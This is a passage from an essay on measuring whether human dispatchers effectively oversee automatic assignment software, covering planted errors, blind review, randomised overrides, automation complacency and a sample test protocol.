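These calculations require knowing which assignments were bad. The firm can create bad assignments itself by replaying an old shift in a simulator with some travel times or closures changed. It then records which errors the dispatcher catches.

Some of the errors should be visible on the board, to test her attention, and others should be discoverable only through a simulated radio call, to test whether she uses private information. The replay should also run at normal speed with the usual phone calls. In an earlier example, a dispatcher had time to examine only 36% of a shift's assignments. If she examines them in no particular order and recognises every bad one she looks at, she will catch about 18 out of 50.

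Simulations tend to contain too many errors, because a realistic number makes the test long and dull. As a result, dispatchers catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would in service. With the best threshold for real conditions, where one in 20 assignments is bad, someone with Ruth's ability would catch 71% of the bad ones. If half were bad, the best threshold would be far lower, and she would catch 94%. So a firm should keep errors about as rare in the test as they are in the service, even though that takes longer.

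In shadow operation, a dispatcher in a separate room sees the live board and works as if she were in charge, but her changes don't take effect. She faces today's traffic, and the firm can plant errors without risk to anyone. But the board soon stops matching her decisions. If she gives job 1 to driver A, A still drives to job 2, and her next decision about A makes no sense. Shadow operation therefore suits tests of single decisions better than tests of how she manages a whole evening.

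Planting errors in live dispatch shows what dispatchers do when they don't know they are being tested, but it is much riskier than showing a security officer a fake weapon on an X-ray, because a bad assignment involves a real driver and a waiting customer. If a firm plants five errors a shift, three shifts a day, and its system for intercepting them fails once in a thousand times, it will send about five drivers a year on trips it knew to be bad. Inventing both the driver and the customer removes that danger, but dispatchers may learn to recognise the fake jobs, which still take time away from real ones. An ambulance service should plant errors only in a simulator.

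### Blind second review

Planted errors only show how a dispatcher handles the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find other mistakes, a second person can review a sample of real assignments without knowing what the software proposed or what the dispatcher did. Otherwise the reviewer may just agree with the software or the dispatcher.

The reviewer has to decide separately whether an assignment was bad and whether the dispatcher could have known it was. The reviewer can judge the assignment by what actually happened, using drivers' location records and the times of road closures. What the dispatcher could have known depends only on the information available in the dispatch room at the time, so the log has to preserve what her display showed. A reviewer who learns the outcome before deciding what she could have known will judge her too harshly.

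Even a careful reviewer can badly distort the result when bad assignments are rare. Suppose he recognises 90% of the bad assignments but also labels 5% of the good ones as bad. He would label about 93 assignments as bad, but only 45 of them would be. Ruth overrode about 37 of the 93, so her hit rate appears to be 40% when it is really 80%. The firm can avoid most of this distortion by having someone check the records for each assignment the reviewer labels as bad before counting it.

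Blind judgement can also be part of the work itself. *Beyond AI advice* examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability p and the software with probability q, the final decision is right with probability

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

If there are two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are independent, blind review is right about 90% of the time when people and software are each right 80% of the time. But if the software is right 95% of the time and people 80%, blind review is right 94.4% of the time, slightly worse than the software alone, and 23% of cases need a second person. For ordinary assignments, then, blind review is more useful for measuring dispatchers than for making decisions. Like all of these methods, it is also limited by what people in the building know.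 If none of them has heard about the bridge, the second person won't know about it either.

### Allowing overrides at random

A hit rate shows whether a dispatcher recognises bad assignments, but not how much her changes help. To measure that, a firm can let a randomly chosen half of her overrides take effect and compare results between the two halves, as Zalando did with discounts.

The comparison has to cover everyone the change affects, because a firm that measured only the job the dispatcher changed would miss any longer waits on other jobs. The firm should compare totals for the whole batch of jobs, or allow overrides only in randomly chosen hours and compare totals for those hours with the rest, so that effects on later jobs count too.

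Such a trial also takes time. Suppose overrides save 2 minutes on average, and the total for a batch typically varies by 8 minutes for other reasons. The firm needs about 250 overrides in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At 40 overrides a shift, collecting both groups takes about 13 shifts. If the true saving is 1 minute, the trial takes four times as long.

The firm has to exempt safety overrides from the trial, so the trial provides no evidence about the ones that matter most. Dispatchers who learn about the exemption may also start labeling every override as safety-related.

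### What better software does to the person checking it

A good test result can go out of date when the software improves. Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of why in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A person can either put effort into checking a case properly or simply follow the machine. As the machine gets more accurate, checking is worth the effort in fewer cases, and the remaining errors get through.

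Suppose a dispatcher takes 20 seconds to check an assignment and saves 6 minutes by catching a bad one. Checking every assignment saves time overall if more than 5.6% of them are bad. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, she should check everything, and if her checks are perfect, she will catch every error. If the software improves until it is wrong 5% of the time, she saves time by checking nothing, and all of those errors get through. In practice, she can also check only the doubtful assignments.

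Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because the applications used real people's scores from an international skills survey. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, with one that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or with a nearly perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and he analysed the recruiters' judgments of the other 32.

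| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

The figures for the two AI groups are estimates that adjust for differences between the recruiters. The effect on time is clear. The evidence for an effect on accuracy is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but that result is only borderline statistically significant. Recruiters with the better AI opened about as many sections of each application as the others did, so they had not disengaged entirely.

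In one result, people who worked with an AI that was right 85% of the time were right only about 74% of the time. They would have done better to follow it every time, because they were usually wrong when they departed from its advice.

This experiment is old. Its algorithms came from a 2020 study, and its recruiters were freelancers on a one-hour job. It still gives a company good reason to repeat its oversight tests after a major software update, because a dispatcher who was good at catching errors when they were common may have stopped looking for them now that they are rare.

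### Whether an override changes anything

Ruth's 40 catches help only if her changes reach the drivers in time and aren't undone. Suppose 4 arrive after the driver has reached the bridge, and the next optimisation run undoes another 6. She has then prevented 30 of the 50 bad trips, or 60%, although her d′ is unchanged. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The Amsterdam court took a similar view when it asked what Uber's risk team had actually done.

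A firm can test whether overrides take effect and last by making them on a copy of the system connected to spare phones, then recording when each change reaches the phone and whether it is still in place ten runs later. The test should include awkward cases, such as a driver losing signal or two dispatchers changing the same job.

The firm should also count how many harmful decisions staff could have stopped, by checking whether information about each one reached them early enough for an intervention to take effect. If staff could have stopped only 20 of 50 harmful assignments, even a perfect dispatcher would have prevented at most 40% of them. The firm would then need to get information to staff faster or set limits on the system in advance.

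Punishment is harder to measure because it may be informal. The firm can check whether dispatchers lost shifts or bonuses, or got a warning, after overrides that were reasonable at the time but turned out badly, particularly unnecessary halts. A low number of complaints is weak evidence if dispatchers are afraid to complain, so someone outside their line of management should also ask them in confidence whether they have left a bad plan alone to avoid trouble.

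### Short reviews and falling override rates

Short review times in the log may suggest that a dispatcher has stopped checking. If she approves 300 assignments in ten minutes, she spends an average of two seconds on each, which is too short to read a route. But three or four seconds may be enough for an experienced dispatcher to see that a parcel is going to the obvious van. A better sign is whether she slows down for difficult cases. If she spends three seconds on both a routine parcel and a trip through a flood warning, she probably isn't reading either. Long reviews don't prove care, because she may have left the screen open while she answered the phone.

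A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the software improves and only 25 of Ruth's 1,000 assignments are bad, instead of 50. If she is as careful as before, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, she makes about 41 overrides instead of 60. If there are still 50 bad assignments but she is exhausted, she might catch 25 and wrongly change 16, which also makes 41. Her overrides may also fall because she has started correcting travel times, and one correction replaces a dozen changes to separate jobs.

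The firm can find out why a dispatcher's override rate has fallen by testing her with a similar set of planted errors every few months. If she catches as many as before, the software or the season has probably changed. If she catches fewer, she is overriding less because she is missing more errors.

### What researchers agree on

Twenty-nine specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a research centre in Germany, in the summer of 2025 to discuss how people can oversee AI. The meeting's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, shows broad agreement that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk and that organisations have to evaluate it repeatedly. The working group on evaluation proposed comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring how well people detect errors, how long they take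 to resolve them, how hard the work is and what it costs. Another group recommended simulations, sandboxes and long-term studies.

This fits the EDPS definition of effective oversight as oversight that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. It also goes beyond checking whether the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues are met.

The largest open question in the report is how much risk reduction is enough. The group on legal challenges concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement, which the law alone can't supply. Fairness raises the same problem, because nobody can measure what share of unfair assignments a dispatcher catches until someone decides which assignments are unfair. The evaluation group listed following the oversight protocol as a possible measure. That is easy to check, but a dispatcher could follow a bad protocol perfectly and still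 let B drive to the bridge.

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of the seminar, distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person can take control when the system fails. The next is error detection, in which the person finds and corrects bad outputs while the system is running. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the system do better together than either does alone. A dispatch room could be excellent at taking over after a crash but poor at catching errors on an ordinary evening, so the firm should state which level it claims to achieve.

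*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists with tests of how people perform. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but these may not reduce the risk. Performance tests provide real evidence, but they need people who know how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The paper suggests using a checklist first and testing where the answers are unclear. In dispatch, a checklist can expose a missing control, but a dispatch room that passes still needs a test, because two dispatchers with the same stop button, like Colin and Ruth, can differ in how well they oversee the system.

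### A test for one dispatch room

The protocol below is for a room where dispatchers supervise automatic assignments. Its numbers are illustrative. The firm should set its own with dispatchers and drivers before it sees any results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards if no standard was set in advance. Someone outside the dispatch department should score the tests.

| What to test | How to test it | Result that counts as nominal |
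|---|---|---|
| Power | Make 50 overrides on a copy of the system with spare phones | Fewer than 45 arrive in time and survive the next ten runs |
| Time | Examine the last 50 harmful assignments | Staff could have stopped fewer than half |
| Detection | Replay 1,000 assignments at normal speed, 50 of them bad | Hits are no better than chance, or fall below the minimum for any dangerous type of error |
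| Live decisions | Blind review of 1,000 assignments that dispatchers left alone and 100 that they changed | Bad assignments are as common among those left alone as among those changed |
| Benefit | Allow a random half of overrides that don't concern safety | Allowing them makes no difference large enough to matter, and the detection test also fails |
| Freedom to act | Check what followed reasonable overrides that turned out badly, and interview dispatchers in confidence | Dispatchers leave bad plans alone because managers punish overrides |

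Oversight that fails the test of power or time is nominal, because a dispatcher's skill can't help if her changes never reach the driver. A failed benefit test is harder to interpret. If overrides make the service slower, the dispatcher has influence but is using it badly, and she needs better information or tighter limits. If overrides make no difference on average, she may still be preventing rare accidents, so the firm should check the detection test before drawing a conclusion.

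Doing better than chance is a very low standard. Someone who changed 6% of assignments at random would catch seven or more of the 50 bad ones only about 3% of the time, so seven catches are enough to show some ability. But few people would want to rely on a dispatcher who misses the other 43. The firm might require dispatchers to catch 70% of bad assignments overall and 90% of those that send drivers into danger. It might also plant more dangerous routes than a normal shift would contain, because ten are too few to tell a 70% catch rate from a 90% one.

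The review of live decisions shows the difference between Ruth and Colin most clearly. Of the assignments Ruth changed, 67% were bad, compared with about 1% of those she left alone. For Colin, both figures were 5%. At two minutes per assignment, reviewing 1,100 takes about 37 hours, and replaying half a shift with four dispatchers takes another 16. A large firm can easily do this once or twice a year and after each major update. A small one could spread the review over several months and share a simulator with other firms.

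The firm should report the results separately for each kind of decision. If the dispatchers catch most long pickups but only 2 of 10 planted trips into floodwater, their oversight of pickup times may be meaningful while their oversight of flood danger is nominal. The firm should then stop citing the dispatchers as its protection against floods. It could stop automatic assignments near the river during flood warnings until it has a direct feed of road closures, and then rerun the flood test.
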